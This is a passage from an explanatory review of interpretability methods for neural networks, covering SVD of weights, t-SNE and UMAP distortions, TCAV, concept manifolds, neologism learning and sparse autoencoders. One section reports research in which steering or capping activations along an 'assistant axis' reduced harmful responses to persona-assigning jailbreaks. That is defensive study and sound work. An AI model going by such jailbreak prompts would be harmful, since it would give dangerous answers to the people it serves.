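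The third matrix passes each slot to its own score with a weight of 1. Its two singular values are equal, so its SVD is not unique. The SVD may return income and moves as the two input directions, or income plus moves and income minus moves, or any other pair at right angles, and all of these are correct. When two singular values are close but not equal, a little noise in the weights is enough to mix their directions, so neither direction means much on its own. The matrix that writes the three overlapping features into two neurons also has no unique SVD, since both its singular values are 1.22.

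In a language model, people can label some of the pieces with tokens from the vocabulary. If a matrix writes to the residual stream, each of its u directions has as many entries as the stream. Multiplying that direction by the matrix that produces the logits gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as the label. In the phone network, the largest piece of the second matrix writes to the moves slot, so "refuse" scores highest.

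Researchers who tried this on GPT-2 models in 2022 found that most of the leading pieces in the later layers produced word lists with a recognisable theme. Random matrices produced no such themes. One piece in an attention head had words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. Deleting this piece lowered the model's probability of "fire" more than deleting other pieces of the same head did, which is better evidence than the word list. But themes were much rarer in the early layers, the largest piece often just listed common words, and removing one piece from one layer rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. The word lists also show only what a piece writes, not which inputs activate it.

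Later work extends this approach. *Beyond Components* splits attention heads and MLP layers into singular directions. On standard tasks, such as working out which of two people a sentence refers to, it finds separate computations inside a single head or layer. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* reports interpretable rank-one pieces in MLP matrices and stresses that, unlike sparse autoencoders, the method needs no extra training.

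A reader who keeps only the largest singular values of a weight matrix may discard things the model has learned. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with those that theory predicts for purely random matrices, on the reasoning that training must have caused any departure. The largest values departed from the prediction, as expected, but so did some of the smallest. The singular vectors for both groups overlapped considerably with the main directions of the model's activations.

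### Maps of near neighbours

PCA and SVD produce straight axes. Many papers include maps in which each point is one input, placed according to the model's activations. These maps usually come from t-SNE or UMAP, whose axes have no meaning of their own. Both methods place points on a page and move them until near neighbours in the original data are also near neighbours on the page.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out how t-SNE does this. First it turns the distances from each point i into shares. Point j's share is

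exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²), divided by the sum of the same expression over all the other points,

where d is the distance from i to j. The program picks σᵢ separately for each point so that the shares are spread over about the same number of neighbours everywhere. The user chooses that number, the perplexity. The program then averages the two shares of each pair (j's share for i, and i's share for j) and divides by the number of points, which gives a closeness P for the pair.

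Next it gives every point a starting position on the page and computes a second closeness, Q, for each pair from their distance D on the page. Q is 1 / (1 + D²), divided by the sum of this over all pairs. Finally it moves the points in small steps to reduce the total of P × log(P / Q) over all pairs. A pair of true neighbours has a large P, so placing them far apart adds a lot to the total. A pair with a P near zero adds almost nothing, and only a general repulsion keeps it apart. The map therefore mainly shows which points are neighbours, and the distances between other points mean little.

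UMAP takes a similar route. As McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) explain in *UMAP*, it links each point to its k nearest neighbours and gives each link a strength of

exp(−(d − ρ) / σ),

where ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and σ is a scale that makes the strengths add up to log₂(k). With 16 neighbours, they add up to 4 for every point, whether it sits in a crowd or on its own. The nearest neighbour always gets the full strength of 1, however far away it is. If two points link to each other with strengths a and b, the combined strength is a + b − ab. UMAP then lets linked points attract each other on the page and pushes each point away from a random sample of others. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP's attraction is stronger than that of t-SNE, which is why its clusters look tighter.

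Both methods rescale distances around each point, which removes information about density, so a tight cluster and a loose one can come out the same size. Bioconductor's *Chapter 5 Visualization*, a guide for biologists, warns that t-SNE inflates dense clusters and compresses sparse ones, and that the positions of distant clusters don't show how they are related. Setting UMAP to use few neighbours can also produce apparent structure from sampling noise, as McInnes and colleagues found when they gave it random points from a solid cube, which has no clusters.

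### How badly the maps distort

A small calculation shows how t-SNE can exaggerate clusters. Suppose a point has two others at squared distances of 1 and 3, and 2σ² is 1. t-SNE gives the nearer one a share of 88% and the farther one 12%. If both squared distances increase by 100, to 101 and 103, the shares stay the same because the extra 100 cancels out of the fraction. Yet the farther point is 73% farther away than the nearer one in the first case, and only 1% in the second. t-SNE uses only the shares to place the points, so it treats the two cases the same.

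Bergam and colleagues base their proof on this property. They show that for any dataset with clusters, there is another dataset whose clusters are arbitrarily weakly separated but whose possible t-SNE maps are exactly the same. They constructed such a dataset for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and the two maps were nearly indistinguishable.

The same paper proves that t-SNE can't show extreme outliers as extreme. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. Another experiment used RoBERTa, a language model, to turn 2,225 BBC news articles into lists of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 specially placed points halved the score for how well the t-SNE map separated the five news topics. Adding 1,100 far-off outliers did no such damage, because t-SNE placed them inside the clusters. A t-SNE map could therefore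 hide rare and strange activations from someone using it to find them.

Biologists use these maps to sort cells by gene activity, and have argued over them for years. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the full data. They scored the difference from 0 (identical neighbours) to 1 (none in common), and the average was consistently above 0.7. A score of 0.7 means that about 14 of the 30 neighbours were kept. They also ranked the cell types by distance from one another, and the rankings on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the full data. Finally, they trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By their measures of distances between and within cell types, the elephant was about as faithful to the data as t-SNE and UMAP.

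In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced the elephant's scores but objected that the measures test only distances. They instead tested how often a cell's type could be predicted from its ten nearest neighbours on the map. The predictions were right over 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% of the time for the elephant and two-dimensional PCA. t-SNE and UMAP also recovered 15% to 40% of the exact neighbours, compared with under 5% for the other two. Because the cell types came from clustering, Lause and colleagues repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and got the same result.

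I think this reply refutes the elephant argument. I'm judging by what the maps are for rather than by either side's preferred measure, and they do group similar cells, which an elephant-shaped map doesn't. But Lause and colleagues agree that the maps distort distances, and they advise against using them for quantitative analysis. The two sides still disagree about exploration. Chari and Pachter consider the maps hopeless for it, while Lause and colleagues recommend them, provided that someone checks each finding in the full data.

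One result that Lause and colleagues offer in defence of the maps is that cell types were much better separated on them than in the full data, which they attribute to distances being unhelpful in high dimensions. Random noise across thousands of dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and adding a constant to all squared distances does not affect t-SNE. Discounting this shared amount cleans the data if the amount is noise, but creates a false gap if it is real. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge the possible benefit, but nobody can tell from the map alone which has happened.

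The limited evidence on neural networks' activations suggests the same caution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) examined DeepRx, a network that decodes radio signals. Clustering its activations after UMAP produced 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Clustering them without UMAP produced 139 clusters that were easier to interpret, some of which corresponded to especially weak or strong signals. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, by contrast, t-SNE and UMAP both showed sensible topics, such as video games and mathematics, that PCA blurred together. These maps are useful for getting ideas about what a model groups together, but they are poor evidence of how separate the groups are.

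### An axis for the assistant's character

A low-dimensional view becomes much more convincing when researchers change the model along one of its axes and the behaviour changes as predicted. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* with the characters that language models can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 240 questions under five different prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They kept the answers that fitted the role and averaged the activations from the middle of the network, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model (many roles had two, for full and partial role-play).

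In PCA, only 4 to 19 components were enough to cover 70% of the variance among these vectors. The first component looked much the same in all three models, with reviewers, evaluators and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at the other. The model's ordinary assistant character was almost at one end of this component and nearer the middle of the others. The later components varied more between models, and Lu and colleagues named them by inspection and with less confidence.

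Those figures are for averages over many answers, and averaging had already removed most of the variation in topic and wording before the PCA. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the same components explained only 19.4 to 33.6% of the variance in activations, so even if a model's character has few dimensions, its activations as a whole have many.

Lu and colleagues used a simpler direction in their experiments, the average activation of the normal assistant minus the average of the role vectors. It is similar to the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer (1 would mean the same direction). They recommend this version because the first component may not be about the assistant in every model.

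Adding the direction to the activations, or subtracting it, changed the models' behaviour. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger, it normally still gave its name as Qwen, but it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience, when it was pushed away from the assistant end. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Pushing towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks, in this case prompts that try to get harmful answers by assigning the model a harmful character.

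Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention, activation capping, which sets a minimum for the activations' position along the axis. With a minimum of 5, it adds 3 units of the direction to activations at position 2 and leaves those at position 7 unchanged. Capping activations in several neighbouring layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

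These experiments show that the direction affects behaviour, which no plot could have shown, but they don't show that one number captures a model's character. A model's distance from the assistant end in its first answer correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it then answered a harmful question. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

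## Concepts as named directions

Researchers named the assistant axis only after they had found it. They can also start from a word, such as "striped", and look for a matching direction inside the network. In the usual sense, a concept is a property that a person can recognise and usually name, and that researchers propose as the meaning of something inside a model. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, allows for machine-specific concepts, which are coherent, reusable units of information in a network and may have no natural human description.

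### Four claims about a concept

Someone who says that a model "has" a concept may mean that people can decode it from the activations, that the model uses it, that a person would recognise it, or that people have a word for it. Each can be true without the next.

Suppose the phone company's network had a third slot holding the applicant's age, with no outgoing weights. Anyone could read the exact age from the activations, but the slot would not affect any decision.

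A model may also use something that nobody recognises. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players, and AlphaGo won the game. The move may have been based on a general pattern on the board, but people still don't know what that pattern was. In other cases, people recognise something but have no word for it. For example, English has no single word for the warm, sociable cosiness that the Dutch call "gezelligheid", though English speakers can enjoy it.

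Naming a concept doesn't guarantee that people will recognize it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a language model may give a fluent name to a group of texts that only share some vocabulary. A second language model may then approve the name, even though no person would see a concept in those texts.

The four claims need different tests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) illustrates this with two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although one is magnetised, a difference that shows only when a magnet is brought near. A classifier trained on activations is enough to test whether a concept can be decoded. Testing whether the model uses the concept requires changing the activations and observing the output. Testing the other two claims requires asking people.

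### The linear representation hypothesis

Most work on named directions assumes some version of the linear representation hypothesis. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe it as the view that a network's activations are sums of many nearly perpendicular directions, each of which matches a concept that people can understand:

activation = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

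Each d is a direction of length 1, and each z is the strength of one concept. For any given input, most of the z's are zero. If this is right, we can read a concept, at least approximately, with a single dot product with its d, and strengthen it by adding a multiple of d.

The hypothesis makes claims about both geometry and what people find meaningful. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that a set of directions can meet all the geometric conditions even if none of the directions means anything to a person.

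### How TCAV works

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures how sensitive a model's output is to a concept the user chooses. For example, an analyst could use it to test whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises zebras.

She first collects photos of striped things, and random photos as counterexamples. Some of Kim and colleagues' experiments used only 30 images for a concept. She then runs the network on all the photos and records the activations in one layer. If this layer had only two neurons, two striped photos might give (4, 11) and (12, 5), and two random photos might give (1, 7) and (9, 1). No cut-off on either neuron alone would separate the striped photos from the random ones.

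A linear classifier can separate the activations for the two striped photos from those for the two random photos with a straight line. The concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped" is the direction perpendicular to that line, (0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with the activations is 11.2 for each striped photo and 6.2 for each random one.

Next the analyst takes photos of zebras and computes a directional derivative for each, which is the rate at which the zebra logit changes as the activations move along the CAV. If the logit for one photo rises by 0.1 per unit of the first neuron and by 0.3 per unit of the second, the derivative is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.3. Suppose three more zebra photos give 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4. The TCAV score is the share of photos with a positive derivative, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, so it would still be 0.75 if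 the −0.2 were −20, even though moving along the CAV would then lower the zebra logit on average.

A score of 0.75 is not evidence by itself, because a random set of photos also produces a vector and a score. Random vectors score 0.5 on average, because random photos are as likely to produce a vector as its opposite, and reversing a vector turns a score of 0.75 into 0.25. But a single random vector can score far from 0.5. For example, if the zebra logit depended on the activations in the same way for every photo, almost any vector would score exactly 0 or 1.

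Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, with different random counterexamples. They accept the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores directly with those of vectors trained on random images.

Kim and colleagues found that, in two widely used image classifiers, red mattered for recognizing fire engines and stripes for recognizing zebras, as expected. Concept activation vectors (CAVs) can also reveal oddities in the examples used to train them. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the three most similar pictures showed pinstripes.

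A CAV that separates new examples well shows that people can decode the concept from the model's activations. The derivatives give limited evidence about whether the model uses the concept, because they show how the logit would respond to a small push along the CAV, not whether stripes led the model to call a particular animal a zebra. The label "striped" also doesn't prove that the direction represents only stripes.

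### Objections to TCAV

One problem is that a CAV depends on the photos used to train it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained two sets of CAVs for the same 32 concepts in one scene classifier, each set on a different collection of labelled images. The CAVs detected their concepts reasonably well, but the two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, so they were nearly unrelated. The collections differ a lot in content. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other.

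Two CAVs trained on different photos of the same concept can differ without either being wrong. If two neurons both respond to stripes, one set of photos may lead the classifier to rely on the first neuron and another set may lead it to rely on the second. The resulting vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a similarity of zero, though both detect stripes. But the network may use the two neurons differently, and then the TCAV scores would differ as well. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing example images that resemble the model's training data. This makes the result more relevant to the model's normal use, though it doesn't make the CAV unique.

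Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the model recognizes a bathroom by first detecting a screen door. However, the researchers measured difficulty with features from a separate network, so the result is only indirect evidence about the model they were explaining.

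Correlated concepts can make TCAV wrongly indicate that a network uses a concept. Nicolson and colleagues built a set of artificial images, called Elements, in which they control every shape, colour and texture. In one version, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. They trained a network on it to detect, among other things, striped triangles of any colour. Red could be decoded from the network and got a high TCAV score for this class, although colour is irrelevant to it. The network detected the striped triangles in all 2,374 test images that contained them, so it probably wasn't relying on red. Red scored high because the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had become similar.

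An analyst can check for this by comparing the CAVs of related concepts. Better counterexamples may also help. Kim and colleagues propose relative CAVs, which separate one concept from another, such as brown hair from black hair, instead of from random images. In a test on skin cancer images, Nicolson and colleagues' CAVs for medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate with random counterexamples. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% with images that experts had marked as lacking the feature, which is still too low to put much trust in a TCAV score from such a vector.

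TCAV scores can also conflict between layers. In one Elements network, the concept "cross" appeared to count in favour of a class in one layer and against it in the next, though the CAVs for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues measured consistency across layers with a score that is 1 when a concept's influence has the same direction in every layer and 0 when the layers split evenly. The score averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a standard photo classifier. Even splits were rare, but 23% of the Elements scores and 14% of the photo classifier's were 0.5 or lower. With four layers, a three-to-one split gives a score of 0.5.

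They attribute this to different layers representing different aspects of a concept, so that each layer's score measures something slightly different. They recommend testing several layers, which shows where the scores disagree, but the analyst still has to decide what to conclude.

### Whether the concepts are enough

An analyst could find ten concepts with high TCAV scores and still have missed most of what the model does. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure whether a set of concepts contains enough information to recover the model's predictions. They reduce each input's activations to its scores on the chosen concepts and train a small network to turn those scores back into activations. The rest of the original model then makes its prediction from the rebuilt activations. The completeness of the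 set is

(accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the original model − chance).

If the model is 90% accurate, chance is 10% and the concepts alone give 66%, completeness is 56 / 80 = 0.7.

Yeh and colleagues show why this matters with a model whose answer depends on several concepts. In the simplest case, it outputs yes when exactly one of two concepts, a and b, is present. If each concept is present in half of the inputs, independently of the other, predicting the answer from a alone is no better than guessing, so a has a completeness of 0, while a and b together have a completeness of 1.

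TCAV can miss two concepts that a model's score depends on. Suppose the score is a + b − 2ab, where a and b are each 1 when their concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The score is then 1 when exactly one concept is present and 0 otherwise. Increasing a raises the score when b is absent and lowers it when b is present, and vice versa. If half of the inputs that score 1 contain only a and half contain only b, each concept gets a TCAV score of 0.5, the same as a random vector's average.

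High completeness doesn't prove that the model uses the concepts. If red and triangles always occurred together, a set containing "red" could be complete even if the model responded only to triangles. Completeness also doesn't guarantee that people will understand the concepts, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge. Adding concepts can raise the score, but it makes the explanation longer.

### Days of the week in a circle

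A CAV represents a concept as a single direction, but some concepts need more than one. Days of the week are a well-studied example. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days as points around a circle, in calendar order.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Along the direction through Monday, Tuesday and Sunday both have a reading of 0.62, so that reading alone can't distinguish them. It can still identify Monday, which has a reading of 1, while every other day has 0.62 or less. A CAV for "Monday" could therefore work, but "day of the week" needs two dimensions.

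To decide when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of separate features, Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and dog breeds never occur together if each token names only one. The weekday circle fits neither case well, because its two coordinates depend on each other and can be active at the same time.

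To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They changed the starting day's position on the circle and set the rest of that token's activation to its average over the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, compared with about 7 expected from guessing.

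The circle doesn't show how a model does the arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B adds ordinary numbers instead of rotating the starting point around the circle. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues took the internal result of "6 + 8" and put it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they put the result from the months question into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114.

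These findings are compatible if the circle stores which month the question starts from and other parts of the network do the adding. The adding also involves circles, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers instead of every 12 months, so someone who saw only the circle of months would have guessed the wrong method.

### Curved shapes and the gaps between points

Many other concepts may need more than one direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found smooth, often curved arrangements for age, temperature and colour in Llama 3.1 8B. Colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it and lightness as a further dimension. Researchers call such shapes manifolds, though Bhalla and colleagues say the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

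One proposal is that an activation is a sum of points, one from each of the few manifolds relevant to the input. The linear representation hypothesis is then the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray. In the same work, gradually moving activations from one value of a concept to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output probabilities smoothly.

The smooth curve may still be partly an artefact of drawing a line through a few points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the stretches between neighbouring days represent anything in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an early layer's activation around the circle at a steady speed, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The same movement in a later layer changed the output more smoothly, so separate states could look continuous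 depending on the layer chosen.

Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the representation towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle might track time within a day. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size. The team then moved the activation halfway towards the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute, whereas an equally large push off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

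Making prompts ambiguous between two days didn't fill the gaps on the circle either. As the prompts became less definite, the activations mostly moved straight from one day towards the centre instead of around the circle. Seven named points in a shared plane seem to describe weekdays better than a continuous ring does. Gupta and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to colour or temperature, which vary continuously in the world and may do so in the model too.

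### New words for machine concepts

A direction or curve may have a clear role in a model but match no existing word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people should coin words in such cases. If a neuron roughly tracks whether a text is positive, calling it a "sentiment neuron" encourages researchers to assume that it matches the human concept of sentiment, which may be false. A new word would make this assumption less likely.

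Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe anything with enough existing words, but they argue that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. Without the word "house", English speakers would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are useful, but it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title.

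Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding, the list of numbers the model looks up for that word. The training data pairs prompts containing the word with preferred and rejected answers, so the word comes to stand for whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

One such word made Google's Gemma model give more varied answers. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma normally picks 5 and 7 so often that 100 guesses have only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. The new word raised that chance substantially. Another word stood for the kind of answer Gemma rates highly, based on scores it gave its own responses. Requests for "extremely good" answers in this sense produced effusive writing, and Gemma rated those answers 3.8 out of 5 on average. Answers to "extremely not good" requests averaged 3.2,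 and the published example is a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple properties, such as flattery and brevity. On average, the words moved Gemma's answers 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. The researchers also asked Gemma what each word meant, had another model summarise its replies, and put the summary into the prompt in place of the word. These ordinary English summaries worked nearly as well, moving the answers 83% of the way. They did much worse for a word that made Gemma use "like" more often (32%, compared with 103% for the word itself).

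Some of Gemma's one-word explanations would confuse a person. For example, it offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. English speakers don't use "lack" this way, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened the answers of Gemini, another Google model.

Others have since varied the method. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a new word on written definitions of a concept instead of examples of answers. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) reports that new words steered a model better than LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights, when both used the same data and settings. When asked about a new word, the model sometimes made up more words.

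Most of these words stand for properties that people had already named, so they are better evidence that people can control a model than that people can access unfamiliar concepts. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to an unfamiliar concept with a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the word, compared with 28% when it contained examples instead. A person can use the word to request these answers without knowing what they have in common. The experiments tested the models' behaviour, not whether people learned the concepts. In an earlier study, however, four chess grandmasters learned unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero.

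## Concepts found without labels

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of and collected examples for. Other methods search the activations for candidate concepts, which are named later. Most of them record a layer's activations for many inputs and approximate each one as a weighted sum of directions, the form that the linear representation hypothesis assumes. All inputs share the same set of directions, called a dictionary, but each input has its own weights, called codes. The methods differ mainly in how large the dictionary is and which codes they allow.

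### Clusters and factors

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) presents ACE (automatic concept-based explanations), which cuts photos of one class into segments, runs each segment through an image classifier and clusters the activations. Each cluster is a candidate concept. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) explains that the cluster's centre can serve as a concept activation vector, so TCAV can score the concept. In dictionary-learning terms, each segment has a code of 1 for its own cluster and 0 for all the others.

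ACE also discards segments that fit no cluster well. Asphalt appears in almost every photo of a police van, so it forms a cluster, while a patch of grass from a single photo is discarded. The analyst still has to choose the number of clusters. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool based on ACE, by default takes 50 photos per class and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. It sorts the resulting 7,250 segments into ten concepts, even if a different number would suit the class better.

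A clustered segment can belong to only one concept. A later method called CRAFT allows mixtures by applying non-negative matrix factorisation to image patches. This factorisation requires every code and every entry of every direction to be zero or positive, so parts can add up but never cancel. For example, it could split a patch's activations (2, 1, 3) into 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1), where the codes are 2 and 1. If the first direction is strong in patches with wheels and the second in patches with windows, a person would say that this patch shows both.

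### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows mixtures too, but with a much larger dictionary and only a few non-zero codes per input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into codes, and the decoder turns the codes back into an approximation of x:

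f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

W is the encoder's weight matrix, b and c are lists of constants, and each d is a direction of length 1. Researchers usually call the f's feature activations and each pair of an f and a d a feature. Training adjusts W, b, c and the d's to reduce

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is high if the rebuilt activation is far from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. The analyst sets λ to balance accuracy against sparsity. A popular variant called TopK has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest codes, setting the rest to zero.

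The dictionary is larger than the layer because of superposition. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, a dictionary with only one direction per neuron has to drop or merge some of them. Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 most closely. They used an SAE, whose encoder has about the same computing power as one of the model's own layers, because they worried that stronger algorithms for finding the codes might recover features that the language model itself couldn't access.

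### Recovering three features from two neurons

PCA failed on the three features that share two neurons and point 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). An SAE with three features can recover all three directions if each input contains just one of the original features.

If the constants are zero and the three arrows serve as both the encoder's rows and the decoder's directions, the encoder computes the same dot products as in the earlier example. ReLU then leaves a code of 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the other two. The decoder returns that feature's arrow, which matches the input exactly.

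Other solutions also rebuild the activations perfectly. The three arrows add up to zero, so (1, 0) is also 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃, but those codes add up to 4 instead of 1, so the sparsity penalty rules them out. The penalty also rules out other dictionaries, such as one with four directions along the neurons' axes, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). With that dictionary, feature 2 would need codes of 0.5 and 0.87, and the codes would add up to 1.24 on average over the three features.

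No dictionary can bring the sum of the codes below 1. Since every direction has length 1, the codes for an activation must add up to at least the activation's length, and they equal it only if a direction points straight at the activation. The three arrows are therefore the best dictionary, though we could not have shown this from reconstruction alone. The penalty makes the codes slightly too small. With λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the code is 0.95 instead of 1.

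How well the SAE recovers features depends on how often they occur together. When two features occur together, it still recovers each at half strength. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Features 1 and 2 would then always produce (0.5, 0.87). The SAE would learn a single merged feature, because one direction pointing there needs a code of 1, while the two true directions need codes that add up to 2.

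### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same two parts and the same kind of penalty as an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. In the phone company's network, the neuron layer receives (3, 2) for the applicant with an income of 3 and two moves, and the neurons add (0, 2) to it. An SAE trained on the layer's input should reconstruct (3, 2), while a transcoder should use (3, 2) to predict (0, 2).

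An SAE therefore describes what is present at one place in the network, while a transcoder can replace the computation between two places. This is why Turner, Wu and Batson could use a transcoder in place of their tiny transformer's neurons. A transcoder is still an imitation trained on activations, whereas parameter decomposition splits the actual weights.

### From a direction to a name

An SAE returns a numbered list of directions, called features, without names. A person or a language model usually looks at the texts that activate a feature most and suggests a name.

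Finding a feature and naming it can be separate steps. Base64 is a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and three of the 4,096 features in Bricken and colleagues' SAE responded to it. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it was active on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The SAE had already learned this feature, but it would have looked meaningless to anyone who didn't think to decode the strings.

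A bad description can also make a good feature look bad. Most evaluations measure how well a written description predicts a feature's activity. Paulo and Belrose (2026) object in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that this mixes the quality of the description with the quality of the feature.

In the 2023 study, Bricken and colleagues relied mainly on human judgement. One annotator, also an author of the study, scored 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The samples covered weak as well as strong activations, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one if the annotator sees only its strongest activations. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, and the researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable.

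This result persuaded many people that SAEs worked, but it comes from one rater and a very small model, and the neurons of larger models seem much easier to read. The case for SAEs is now probably stronger in the residual stream, where the slots are arbitrary and there are no neurons to read instead. Most later studies examine SAEs trained there.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

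If an SAE reveals what a network has learned, it should find much less in a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model described each sampled feature, and a language model then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the feature.

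In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared. An SAE can find structure that comes from the text rather than from training, because a random network still processes the same word consistently and text consists of many items that each occur rarely.

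Defenders of SAEs replied that the test was too easy. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter argues that random networks produce many single-token features, which are the easiest to describe correctly, for example as "active on this word". Heap and colleagues' data support this. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random copies still responded to only one or a few. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had also shuffled the weights of their small model and found many single-token features, but couldn't make much sense of the others.

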